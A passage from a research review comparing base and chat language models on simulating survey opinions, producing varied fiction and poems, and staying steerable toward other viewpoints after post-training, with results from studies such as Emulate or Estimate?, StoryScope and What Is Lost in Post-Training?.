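All these studies relied on the probabilities of option letters. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed that this method makes chat models look worse than they are. In one test, they told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities for "H" and "T" were far from that bias, although it could state the bias correctly or write a sequence of 30 flips that roughly matched it.

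GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both estimated the spread of human opinions more accurately than they reproduced it. Averaged over three sets of questions, GPT-4's letter probabilities had a total variation distance of 0.550 from the human answers, much worse than the 0.363 of a uniform guess. The distance fell to 0.278 when GPT-4 wrote out 30 answers in a row, and to 0.229 when it stated percentages. The gap between these two methods was larger for Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0.325 with written answers and 0.226 with percentages. Chance may explain part of this gap, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

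On two of the three sets, Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate how various groups had answered. The distance between these estimates and the groups' actual answers was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages. The researchers consider human accuracy a low bar, because people are known to misjudge the other party's views. Their experiment included no base models, so it could not show whether post-training caused the difference between describing opinions and producing them.

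### Emulation and estimation in matched models

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison. In what they call *emulation*, a model answers as one respondent at a time and the researchers add up the answers. In *estimation*, the model states the distribution directly. They tested the base and chat versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 four-option economic questions from a September 2019 Pew survey. The models answered first with no description of the respondent, and then as Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

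For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers to every question in each condition without seeing the options, which removed the bias towards option A. Base models continued an interview in which the participant had just said, for instance, "I am a Democrat." Chat models were instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. Another language model then assigned each answer to one of the four options. For estimation, the models saw the options and filled in percentages.

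The table gives the TVD averaged over the seven conditions. A uniform guess scores 0.271, and lower is better.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, chat | Estimation, base | Estimation, chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better at emulation in every condition, on both TVD and Wasserstein distance. Chat models were usually better at estimation. The exception was Olmo 3 7B, whose chat version was better than the base model at estimating the general public's answers (0.175 against 0.235) but much worse at estimating those of very conservative people (0.370 against 0.268). Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, had the lowest distance of all, 0.142.

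The chat models' emulated answers were also very similar in wording. The overlap in two-word sequences between pairs of answers was 8 to 14 times as high as for the base models, even though the researchers had set the chat models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

The base models did better than the chat models, but it is less clear that they simulate people well. They beat a uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on TVD. The base version of Olmo 3 32B was slightly worse than the guess on average. Base models seem to put their answers in roughly the right part of the scale without getting the share of each answer right. The chat models never beat the guess on TVD when emulating.

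The results for the two parties help to answer the objection that base models do well because their answers are close to uniform. Real Republicans' answers were closer to uniform than real Democrats' answers, with distances of 0.250 and 0.325, so a model answering at random would match Republicans better. All three base models matched Democrats better, with distances of 0.237 to 0.260 for Democrats and 0.276 to 0.299 for Republicans. They were therefore not just answering at random, although they may have leaned towards Democratic views whoever they were simulating.

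Base and chat models received different prompts, so some of the gap between them may come from the wording. The language model that sorted the answers could use only 79 to 87 per cent of those from the base models, and its classifications matched a research team member's on 74 per cent of a sample. The models were also trained on text from years after the 2019 survey. Nobody knows whether the pattern extends beyond economic opinion, or whether it holds for the largest models, because their developers have not released the base versions.

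### Why group differences shrink or grow

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the TVD between the answers of each pair of the six groups. In base models, the differences averaged about 70 per cent of those among real people. In chat models, they were about twice as large as the real ones. If real Democrats and Republicans differed by 0.20 on a question, a typical base model would show a difference of 0.14 and a typical chat model 0.40.

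Base models were also better at showing which groups are far apart and which are close. The rank correlation with the human differences was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for chat models. The two Olmo 3 32B models were almost equal, however, at 0.61 for base and 0.59 for chat. The 32B chat model had therefore kept much of the ordering while exaggerating the distances.

The base models' figure could arise if three in ten simulated respondents ignored the stated group and answered like anyone else. Every difference between groups would then shrink to 70 per cent of its size. Such a mixture seems plausible for a model given only one line of interview.

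The chat models' exaggeration looks like stereotyping, which is how Grief-Albert and colleagues interpret it. For example, Meister and colleagues found that chat models playing Democrats answered that they were "very likely" to read a given book 25 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for real Democrats. Giving the models five examples of how the group had answered other questions greatly reduced the error. Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in their large simulated population, where personas explained far too much of the variance.

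But concentration can exaggerate differences between groups without any stereotype. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans answer yes to a question. The real distance is 0.10. A model that always gives each group's majority answer would have every Democrat saying yes and every Republican saying no, so its distance would be 1. If both groups had the same majority answer, its distance would be 0. The average over many questions could be too large even if the model got every majority right.

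### Where chat models do better

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the finding that base models simulate public opinion better than chat models. It tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey and behavioural data, with scores scaled so that a uniform guess gets 0 and a perfect match gets 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, while the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Among larger models, the chat versions consistently beat their base versions.

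Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate estimation, where a model describes a group's answers, from emulation, where it answers as a member of the group would. Hu and colleagues asked chat models to state percentages but took base models' answers from the probabilities they gave each answer letter, so their main comparison is between chat models estimating and base models emulating. When they used letter probabilities for chat models as well, their scores fell sharply, in many cases far below zero.

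The benefit of post-training also depended on how much people disagreed. Across 13 pairs of models, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed and lowered it on the most divided ones. Much the same pattern would appear if the base models answered almost uniformly, since such answers are badly wrong when people agree and nearly right when they are split. In a statistical analysis, the chat models' lower entropy accounted for a loss of 1.74 points, while other effects, probably better instruction-following, accounted for a gain of 6.46 points.

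Their scores for successive versions of OLMo 2 are comparable because all the versions stated percentages. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the score rose from 11.3 to 19.8 in the 32-billion-parameter model and from −20.5 to 9.4 in the 13-billion model, but fell from −11.4 to −19.6 in the 7-billion model. Preference training can reduce variety, but it can evidently also make a model better at describing other people's opinions.

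Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a different limit on the base-model advantage. They had 120 pairs of base and chat models predict about 10,000 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. They scored each model by how well the probabilities it gave to the possible choices correlated with what people did. Base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. But chat models won by about four to one on games played only once and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also won in the first round of the longer games.

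Shapira and colleagues propose that post-training shifts predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. Such predictions work for a simple choice between lotteries but fail when a player cheated in round three retaliates in round four. A loss of variety alone does not easily explain this reversal, because it would make a model too confident in the first round as well as in later ones.

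They also gave both models in a pair the same prompts, which Grief-Albert and colleagues did not do. Base models still won five to one when both models received plain text, and by a similar margin when both received the chat template. The plain-text result counts somewhat against the version of the suppression view in which a chat model writes much like its base model without the template. However, the win counts don't measure how large the differences were, and choosing "accept" or "reject" is a small part of voicing a character.

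### Knowing an opinion and voicing it

When the chat version of Olmo 3 32B was asked to estimate Republican opinion directly, its estimate had a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.181 from actual Republican opinion. When it answered as individual Republicans, one at a time, the TVD was 0.421. Both results came from the same weights, so the larger error cannot be mainly due to a lack of information about what Republicans think. Base models also estimated opinion better than a uniform guess in most conditions, which suggests that much of this information comes from pre-training and that post-training preserved it.

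The model's good estimates of group opinion rule out the idea that post-training has erased its knowledge of other people's views. They don't show that the network still contains other characters, because a model that states percentages is speaking as the assistant. On the suppression view, this knowledge could still support a Republican character, but a short instruction fails to bring it out. On the replacement view, the assistant knows a great deal about Republicans but plays them badly. Both views predict that the model will estimate opinions well and emulate people poorly.

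Meister and colleagues suggest having the model output the percentages and using a separate program to draw the respondents from them. That would correct the number of simulated residents who oppose closing the library, but their letters would be just as alike because the chat model would still write each one.

Chat models may distort even the stated opinions of some kinds of people. Hu and colleagues report that their five best models, all chat models, often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, traits that developers train an assistant not to have. Other causes are possible, since the same breakdown does not include base models for comparison.

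### An assistant playing respondents, or plain loss of entropy

Grief-Albert and colleagues propose that a chat model simulates people indirectly. Drawing on the persona selection model, they suggest that post-training has made the assistant the speaker, so a request for a Republican produces an assistant imitating a Republican. On this account, the imitations lose variety because one character produces them all, whereas a base model can write as the Republican directly.

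They concede that post-training might instead have lowered the entropy of the output without any of this structure. The chat models' similar wording and exaggerated group differences fit either explanation. Their good estimates do too, because a model can state a distribution as percentages in one answer, and low entropy doesn't make a single correct answer harder to give.

A first test would need no new training. For each question and group, researchers could sharpen the base model's distribution of answers, as a lower temperature would, until its entropy matched the chat model's. Suppose the base model's simulated Republicans split 40, 35, 15 and 10 per cent across four options. A temperature of 0.25 would change these shares to about 62, 36, 1 and 0 per cent. If entropy loss is the whole explanation, the chat model's shares should be close to these. If most of its Republicans choose the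 third option, something has changed which answers they favour as well as how much their answers vary.

Such a change could have causes other than an imitating assistant, so a training experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on interviews in which each group always gives the base model's most common answer for that group. This would lower the entropy without introducing an assistant. They could train a second copy as an assistant, but with many different good answers to every prompt, so that its entropy stayed high. Both copies would then answer the Pew questions as Democrats, Republicans and the other groups, using the same prompts. If low entropy is the cause, the first copy should emulate people badly and the second should do well. If the assistant is the cause, the second copy should still emulate Republicans badly, however varied its answers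 are when it responds as the assistant.

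## How uniform the fiction of chat models is

Fiction can show more of a model's character range than survey answers, which are too short to reveal much of a speaker's manner. A story needs a narrator and usually has several speakers. But fiction can be uniform in two ways. The same narrator may tell much the same story every time, with similar plot turns and the same kind of ending. Or the characters may all talk alike, so that the retired teacher, the councillor and the teenager share the same vocabulary and manners. Most of the evidence is about how similar the stories are, although how similar the speakers are is a more direct test of character range.

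### Base and chat models with the same prompts

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared five base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with their chat versions. They took 53 prompts, each with at least 50 human replies, from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people post premises for others to turn into stories. For each prompt, every model wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a different human reply. Without these openings, the base models often produced text that was repetitive or not a story.

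In all five pairs, the chat model's stories were less varied in wording and meaning than the base model's. The drop was smallest for Llama 3.1 8B. Variety of meaning also fell in Olmo 3. Using 50 different openings probably made every model's stories look more varied than a single prompt would have.

When the researchers gave the chat models the same plain-text prompt as the base models, the chat models' stories were more varied than inside the chat template, but still less varied than the base models' stories. Shapira and colleagues' plain-text result for games is consistent with this. However, the story prompt began with the words "Writing prompt" and labeled what followed as a story, so it may still have looked like a user's request.

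*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and by two chat models made from it, Meta's own and Tulu 3. Each model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each subject, the researchers picked five poems per model at random and had online workers compare them in pairs. In separate sets of comparisons, workers judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The researchers used the 720 comparisons in total to rank the 15 poems on each subject.

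The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, but never the most pleasant. Readers preferred a chat-model poem on three subjects and a base-model poem on the fourth. In the printed examples about coffee, the base model writes about adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters, while both chat models write about aroma and morning.

If the three models were equally original, the base model would win all four contests only about once in 81 attempts. But a contest with a single winner favours a model whose poems vary widely, because its best poem can win even if its typical poem is ordinary. So the result shows that the base model can write more original poems than its chat versions, though it may not usually do so.

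### Repeated plots

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up", in which the narrator asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman said to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. A bakery appeared as a landmark in 16.

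To measure such repetition, the researchers cut each story into segments, stopped it at various points and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each point. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the share of continuations starting after segment $j$ that contain an event like the one in segment $i$. The segment's score is then

$$-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}},$$

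where $\lambda$ is 0.9, so repetitions that appear after less of the story count for more. An event that recurs in ten of every twenty continuations scores 0.69, and one that recurs in one of every twenty scores 3.0. For an event that never recurs, the logarithm would be infinite. The highest printed scores are 13.82, which suggests that the researchers replaced zero with one in a million. This probably exaggerates how rare some events are, since an event that a model writes one time in ten has a 12 per cent chance of being absent from 20 continuations.

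Xu and colleagues scored stories written from 50 r/WritingPrompts premises and 50 television plot summaries. Human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and the chat version of Llama 3 70B. When GPT-4 wrote the alternative continuations for Llama's stories, the stories' scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points, whereas human stories scored more than 6 points higher than Llama's. The two companies' models therefore repeated each other's plots almost as often as their own. The scores correlated moderately (0.55) with four readers' ratings of how surprising each segment was.

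The study includes no base model, so it cannot show that post-training caused the repetition. It also compares every story only with continuations by language models. A human story would therefore score well even if twenty people had all continued it the same way, as long as the models had not done so too. The 50 human replies to each of Peeperkorn and colleagues' prompts could provide the missing comparison among human writers.

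GPT-4 judged whether two events matched and was told to ignore names, so repeated names would not affect the scores. Springer and colleagues did include the main character's name among their eight labels for Qwen and Llama stories, but variety in names may have fallen by more or less than variety overall.

### Likeness between different companies' models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies converge on similar answers. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. According to the paper, the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

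Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, with some answers offering several metaphors. They also labelled 2,150 answers from 43 models in the original project and found that 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving. The river cliché dominated, alongside many rarer comparisons. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried, which makes time a favourable example for the original claim.

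Their more serious objection is to the baseline used in *Artificial Hivemind*. The paper counted two answers as convergent when their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, whose similarity is typically about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of same-prompt pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

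Neither study collected metaphors from people. Comparing time to a river is an old idea, and human writers might do it often too. If 70 per cent of them did, a figure of 80 per cent for chat models would be a small difference.

### Narrators, endings and moral tone

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of recent models, *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 short stories from published anthologies and had a language model reduce each to a short prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash labelled both the human and the model stories by 304 features. The table gives the share of stories that have each of a selection of these features.

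| Feature | Human stories (%) | Chat models' stories (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| External description introduces the main character | 30 | 52 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52 | 77 |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34 | 59 |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 38 | 81 |
| No subplots | 57 | 79 |
| Protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 46 | 69 |
| Story resolves through inner understanding or acceptance | 27 | 47 |
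| Protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59 | 38 |

A typical chat model's narrator thus explains the point of the story, and the protagonist comes to terms with events. These habits persist when the wording changes. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite clichés and purple prose in 278 of its own stories, a classifier that used only narrative features still separated them from human stories almost as well as before.

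Each model also has habits of its own. Gossip drives the plot in 64 per cent of GPT-5.4's stories, compared with 44 to 55 per cent for the other sources. Claude's stories escalate less and tend to have epilogues, and their narrative voice is the most uniform of all. A classifier given only narrative features correctly identified a story's source, either one of the five models or a human, 68 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. But its most frequent mistakes all confused one model with another, so the models still resemble each other more than they resemble human authors.

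The study's design may explain some of the gap with human authors. The anthologies include Poe and Dickens, and older conventions may partly explain why human narrators address the reader more often. A short prompt may also leave out the subplots of the story it came from. The study has no matched base model, so it cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of pre-training.

The comparison of variety is harder to interpret. On average, human stories lay about a fifth further from the centre of their group than a single model's stories did from theirs. But the human stories came from many authors, and even a very inventive novelist's stories would vary less than those of many writers, so the model's smaller spread is not obviously a sign of uniformity. However, much of the spread must come from the prompts, which differed from story to story. Each model wrote only one story per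 prompt, so the study does not measure how often it would repeat itself.

### Whether newer models write more varied fiction

Several results suggest that newer models have improved. The river metaphor was less common in Schaeffer and colleagues' newer models than in the original project's models. GPT-5.4 subverted expectations in 41 per cent of its stories, compared with 27 to 36 per cent for the other chat models, and its ensemble casts were as large as those in human stories. Chat models wrote about half (41) of the 83 stories with the rarest combinations of narrative features in *StoryScope*'s test set, though they wrote five-sixths of all the stories.

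Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to rush from a surprising event to an abrupt resolution. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues describe Gemini 3 Flash's endings as tidy and extended. Newer models may have learned to pace a story, or the difference may come from story length, since Xu and colleagues' r/WritingPrompts stories were far shorter than those in *StoryScope*.

Editors and judges may also be accepting some AI fiction. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists 2026 articles alleging that AI wrote a prize-winning story published in *Granta*. Russell and colleagues report that the publisher Hachette withdrew a novel in March 2026 over similar allegations. Even if the allegations are true, one good story shows what a model can write with some human selection and editing, but it isn't evidence that a hundred stories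 from the same model would differ from one another.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a model's age. The two sets of river metaphors, for instance, came from different developers' models and slightly different prompts. Giving successive versions of one developer's model the same prompts would be a much better test. The matched comparisons by Peeperkorn and colleagues and by West and Potts used models released in 2024 or earlier. Olmo 3 is from 2025, and its stories still became much less varied in post-training, but a model with 7 billion parameters may not be representative of the leading ones.

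### Variety lost with the bad writing

Readers and automated judges often prefer the more uniform writing. In the Olmo 3 study, the judge almost always chose the chat models' stories over the base model's. In West and Potts's contests, the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If developers train on preferences like these, models will learn to write pleasant poems whether or not they are original.

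Some of the lost variety was surely bad writing, such as stories that repeat themselves or turn into a different document partway through. Peeperkorn and colleagues used two measures that help distinguish a loss of bad stories from a loss of good ones. *Precision* is the share of a model's stories that lie close to human stories in embedding space. *Recall* is the share of human stories that lie close to the model's. Removing only bad stories should raise precision and leave recall unchanged. Post-training raised precision but lowered recall, which suggests that it also removed kinds of stories that people write.

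This evidence is weaker than it looks. The method draws a circle around each story, just wide enough to reach the third-nearest story from the same source. A base model's odd, scattered stories are far from their neighbours, so their circles are large and may include human stories that hardly resemble them. This could account for some of the base models' higher recall.

Readers can prefer uniform stories because they usually judge only one story, or one pair, at a time. Xu and colleagues point out that a plot can seem inventive on first reading and mechanical after ten more stories from the same prompt. A reader who sees only one Kafka continuation has no reason to object to the bakery. Each of a chat model's stories could be better than the base model's even if the collection as a whole is worse. To test this, researchers would have to ask readers to choose between sets of ten stories.

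### One narrator or one character

Stories can be very similar to each other and still contain distinct characters. Suppose a chat model writes ten stories about the library. In each, the teacher, the councillor and the teenager speak in turn at a council meeting, the library survives, and the narrator closes with a thought about community. The plot never varies, so its entropy is zero, and embeddings of the stories would lie close together. Yet the teacher may be precise, the councillor evasive and the teenager rude, so that every line of dialogue identifies its speaker. If the three speak equally often, each line then carries $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, of information about who is speaking, which is the maximum possible with three speakers.

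Now suppose another model writes ten stories with ten different plots, one set in a submarine and another in a monastery, but all the characters speak in the same courteous, complete sentences. The entropy of the plot is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, while a line of dialogue carries no information about its speaker. A measure of variety between stories would rank these stories far above the library stories, even though only the library stories have distinct characters.

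Peeperkorn and colleagues' diversity scores, Xu and colleagues' work on repeated events and the counts of river metaphors all compare one text with another to measure whether a narrator tells similar stories. Even a prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026) that asks models for more diverse stories lists eight things to vary, including the narrator and main character, but not how the characters talk.

*StoryScope* comes closer to examining dialogue. It finds that chat models' characters often debate philosophy, but this is only weak evidence that they sound alike, since a monk and a drunk can debate the same question in very different voices. It also labels each story for heteroglossia, the presence of several distinct voices in one text. This feature helps to identify Claude's stories but is not among the 30 that most reliably separate human stories from those of all five models. Its absence from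 that list could have several causes, including wide differences between the models, and one label for a whole story is a crude measure of how its characters speak.

A more direct test would remove the names from a story's dialogue and ask readers which lines belong to the same speaker. Researchers could compare stories that people, base models and chat models wrote from the same prompts. The lines would have to concern the same subject, or readers could identify a councillor just because she mentions the budget. If readers did much worse with the chat models' stories than with the base models', post-training would have made the characters more alike.

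### What uniform fiction implies under each view

On the suppression view, chat models write similar stories because requests rarely specify a narrator, so they default to the one that post-training made most likely. An opening in another narrator's voice should then bring back more of the base model's range. Peeperkorn and colleagues' human openings did not fully restore it, even in plain text, but they were only 20 tokens long (about 15 words), which may be too little evidence to overcome a strong default. If the view is right, the gap between base and chat models should shrink steadily with openings of 100, 500 and 2,000 words. A gap that stayed the same would be evidence against the view.

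According to the replacement view, the assistant writes every story. Narrators who spell out the lesson and protagonists with fewer moral ambiguities are roughly what one would expect from a helpful, well-meaning author. Other habits fit the view less well. *StoryScope* labels the settings of 88 per cent of Gemini's stories as bleak and oppressive, and a cheerful assistant would be unlikely to choose such settings. The strong form of the view predicts that even a villain or a six-year-old will sound like the assistant, so it also needs evidence from dialogue. Moralising narrators are not enough evidence, because a human author can moralise in every book and still write convincing villains.

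On the variety view, uniform fiction is one case of a general narrowing and needs no special explanation based on who is speaking. West and Potts's other experiments support this. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the chat models strongly favoured 7, while the base models' answers were much more even. Choosing a number involves no narrator, plot or moral, so whatever narrowed those answers could have narrowed the stories as well. A general cause could still have reduced the number of characters, but the repeated bakeries and rivers are poor evidence that it did.

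## Whether a chat model can still voice other views and people on request

Most of the evidence so far comes from prompts that don't specify a speaker or identify one only in a phrase. A user can describe a different speaker in much more detail. If that always worked, post-training would have changed only a chat model's default behaviour, and anyone who could write a good prompt could still get the full range of characters.

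A model can have a narrow default and still be fully steerable, and developers may want this. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan. They call it "default collapse" when a model's default concentrates on one perspective, and they test whether the training that causes it also makes the model harder to steer.

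### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite ends of one of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another is uncertainty avoidance, which includes a choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary flexible.

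For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of twelve runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini only, and RLHF to Llama-3.1 only. Each run went three times through about 220 to 250 multiple-choice questions, in both answer orders. The training always favoured the same side unless the researchers deliberately added disagreement. They then tested the models on other questions, including all those about work and family, which they had left out of training.

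There were three tests:

- *Default*: the prompt contains the question and no viewpoint.
- *Steering*: the prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model to answer according to it. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- *Recognition*: the prompt describes one side and asks which of the two actions expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

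The researchers also removed the answer options and had the models reply in their own words. Another language model rated the position of each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 under supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the twelve runs. One update is one training step on one question.

| Measure | Start | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
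| Steerable questions, multiple choice (%) | 88 | 27 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Own words, no instruction (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Own words, told to take the other side (7 = other side) | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

All three models chose the trained side on nearly every new question within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more gradually but almost as far, and recognition in Llama dropped from 76 to 11 per cent. The results for work and family were about the same as for the other topics, so the models had learned to favour one end of the dimension and not just particular answers.

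After 1,314 updates, Llama almost never chose the opposing option on the multiple-choice test when told to, but its written answers still leaned towards the opposing side when it was given that instruction. On a scale from 1 (full agreement with the trained side) to 7 (full agreement with the opposing side), the final models' written answers scored 1.91 without the instruction and 5.12 with it. The instruction thus moved them 63 per cent of the way to full agreement with the opposing side. Before training, it had moved them 76 per cent of the way, from 4.00 to 6.28. Judged by its written answers, Llama had become somewhat harder to steer, whereas the multiple-choice test suggests that it could hardly be steered at all.

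### How hard the training pushes

The size of the loss depends on the training method and on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. DPO moved GPT-4.1 mini's default almost completely to the trained side at every penalty weight. With a strong penalty, at a weight of 2, the model still kept most of its steerability and could follow both instructions on more than 80 per cent of the questions, compared with fewer than 25 per cent at a weight of 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues report the inverse of these weights.)

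After RLHF, Llama chose the trained side by default more often when the penalty was weaker, on 52 per cent of questions at a penalty weight of 0.2 and 92 per cent at 0.001. But in free text, the models with stronger penalties were slightly harder to steer, with an average score of 4.3 at a weight of 0.1 and 5.4 at 0.001. General damage to the model probably explains part of this difference. At a weight of 0.1, the two answer letters received only 13 per cent of the next-token probability in the multiple-choice test, and the judge rejected 31 per cent of the free-text answers as malformed.

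The default collapsed even when the preference data was not unanimous. In some runs, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions. The reward model still scored the majority's answer higher on most questions, and at the weakest penalty the default moved about as far as it had with unanimous data (93 per cent, compared with 92). With 45 per cent of the labels reversed, it still reached 70 per cent. A modest majority among the people who rate answers could therefore be enough to make one view the default almost everywhere. Dierking and colleagues propose to prevent this with a method called stance-distribution matching.

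### Inability and refusal

A model that fails to give the collectivist answer on request may be unable to tell which answer is collectivist, or may recognize it and still give the other one. Dierking and colleagues call the first a "can't" failure and the second a "won't" failure, and they count a question as "won't" if the model passes the recognition test but fails the steering test. In most steering failures during training, the model also failed the recognition test, and only a small share looked like refusal.

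The recognition test may exaggerate the inability, though. A model that has learned to pick the individualist option whatever the question will fail every time, even if it can tell the two options apart. Llama's written answers suggest something like this, because they leaned towards the opposing side on request, which required some idea of what that side would favour.

The recognition test also missed some of what the models could do before training. The starting Llama was steerable on 88 per cent of the questions but passed the test on only 76 per cent, so it must have followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where it failed to recognise the two sides.

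The link between the two abilities was weaker still on real survey questions. Dierking and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning with political questions from Pew Research Center polls on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Training towards one group reduced steerability from 46 to 31 per cent but raised recognition from 13 to 33 per cent, so a failure to recognise the other side cannot explain the loss of steerability. The researchers say their results do not establish that one loss causes the other.

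### Why released models may differ

Dierking and colleagues chose one-sided training so that they could attribute any loss to it, and they say it is not meant to describe deployed models. A developer's training data cover many subjects and include requests to argue for a view, write in someone else's style or play a part. If trainers reward good responses to such requests, they are rewarding steerability directly. In the experiment, no training example asked for the other side. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with a different random order of questions.

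The starting models are another limitation. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished chat model, so its results show the effect of further training on a chat model, not how a chat model differs from its base. However, GPT-4.1 mini was highly steerable before the experiment began, which shows that ordinary post-training can leave steerability largely intact.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the released chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models. Each prompt contained a task description and a series of examples, often from a single person, and the model had to predict the next item. This steers the model mainly through evidence about the person, whereas Dierking and colleagues used an explicit instruction.

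Chat models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what chat models train on. The chat models had not become worse at learning from examples in general, since their accuracy on eight sets of ordinary capability tasks rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2.

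Accuracy understates the change. One task gave the models up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had them predict the next. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1 per cent in the base version to 40.4 per cent in the chat version, but its average loss, the negative log of the probability it gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the real answer fell from about 22 to 2 per cent, compared with a fall from about 21 to 17 per cent in Llama. Gemma's chat version picked the right answer almost as often as the base version, but it was far too confident in its picks. Most of the damage on this task was therefore a loss of entropy rather than of information about the person.

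Longer text gave a similar result. The chat models predicted the actual text worse than their base models did in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2. When the task was to predict messages that people had typed to chatbots, the loss per message rose from 69 to 117 for Gemma and from 72 to 78 for Llama.

Sorensen and colleagues tried the chat models with both plain-text and chat-style prompts and reported whichever worked better. Removing the chat formatting was therefore not enough to restore the base models' predictions, as in Shapira and colleagues' games. The difference between Llama and the other two suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on the developer's training.

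### Simulated people who converge

Prompting a model to answer as one person at a time can appear to work even when the simulated population as a whole is wrong. Xiao and colleagues use the term "persona collapse" for agents that converge on similar behaviour despite receiving distinct profiles, even though each looks faithful to its own. Their 1,144 personas wrote self-introductions, completed a 44-item personality questionnaire and rated 131 moral dilemmas. The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real Americans.

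To measure *coverage*, they draw a sphere around each real person's answers, wide enough to reach a set number of that person's nearest neighbours, and calculate the share of spheres that contain at least one simulated person. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, at 0.80, and the other general-purpose models scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Using more personas did little to improve coverage. In seven of the eight models, the simulated people also formed tighter clusters than the real ones.

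Part of the clustering may come from the prompts, because each profile sets personality traits to low, neutral or high. Even a model that followed these profiles perfectly would give clustered answers, whereas real people vary continuously. But Qwen3-32B's answers also split into clusters when the profiles came from the real participants.

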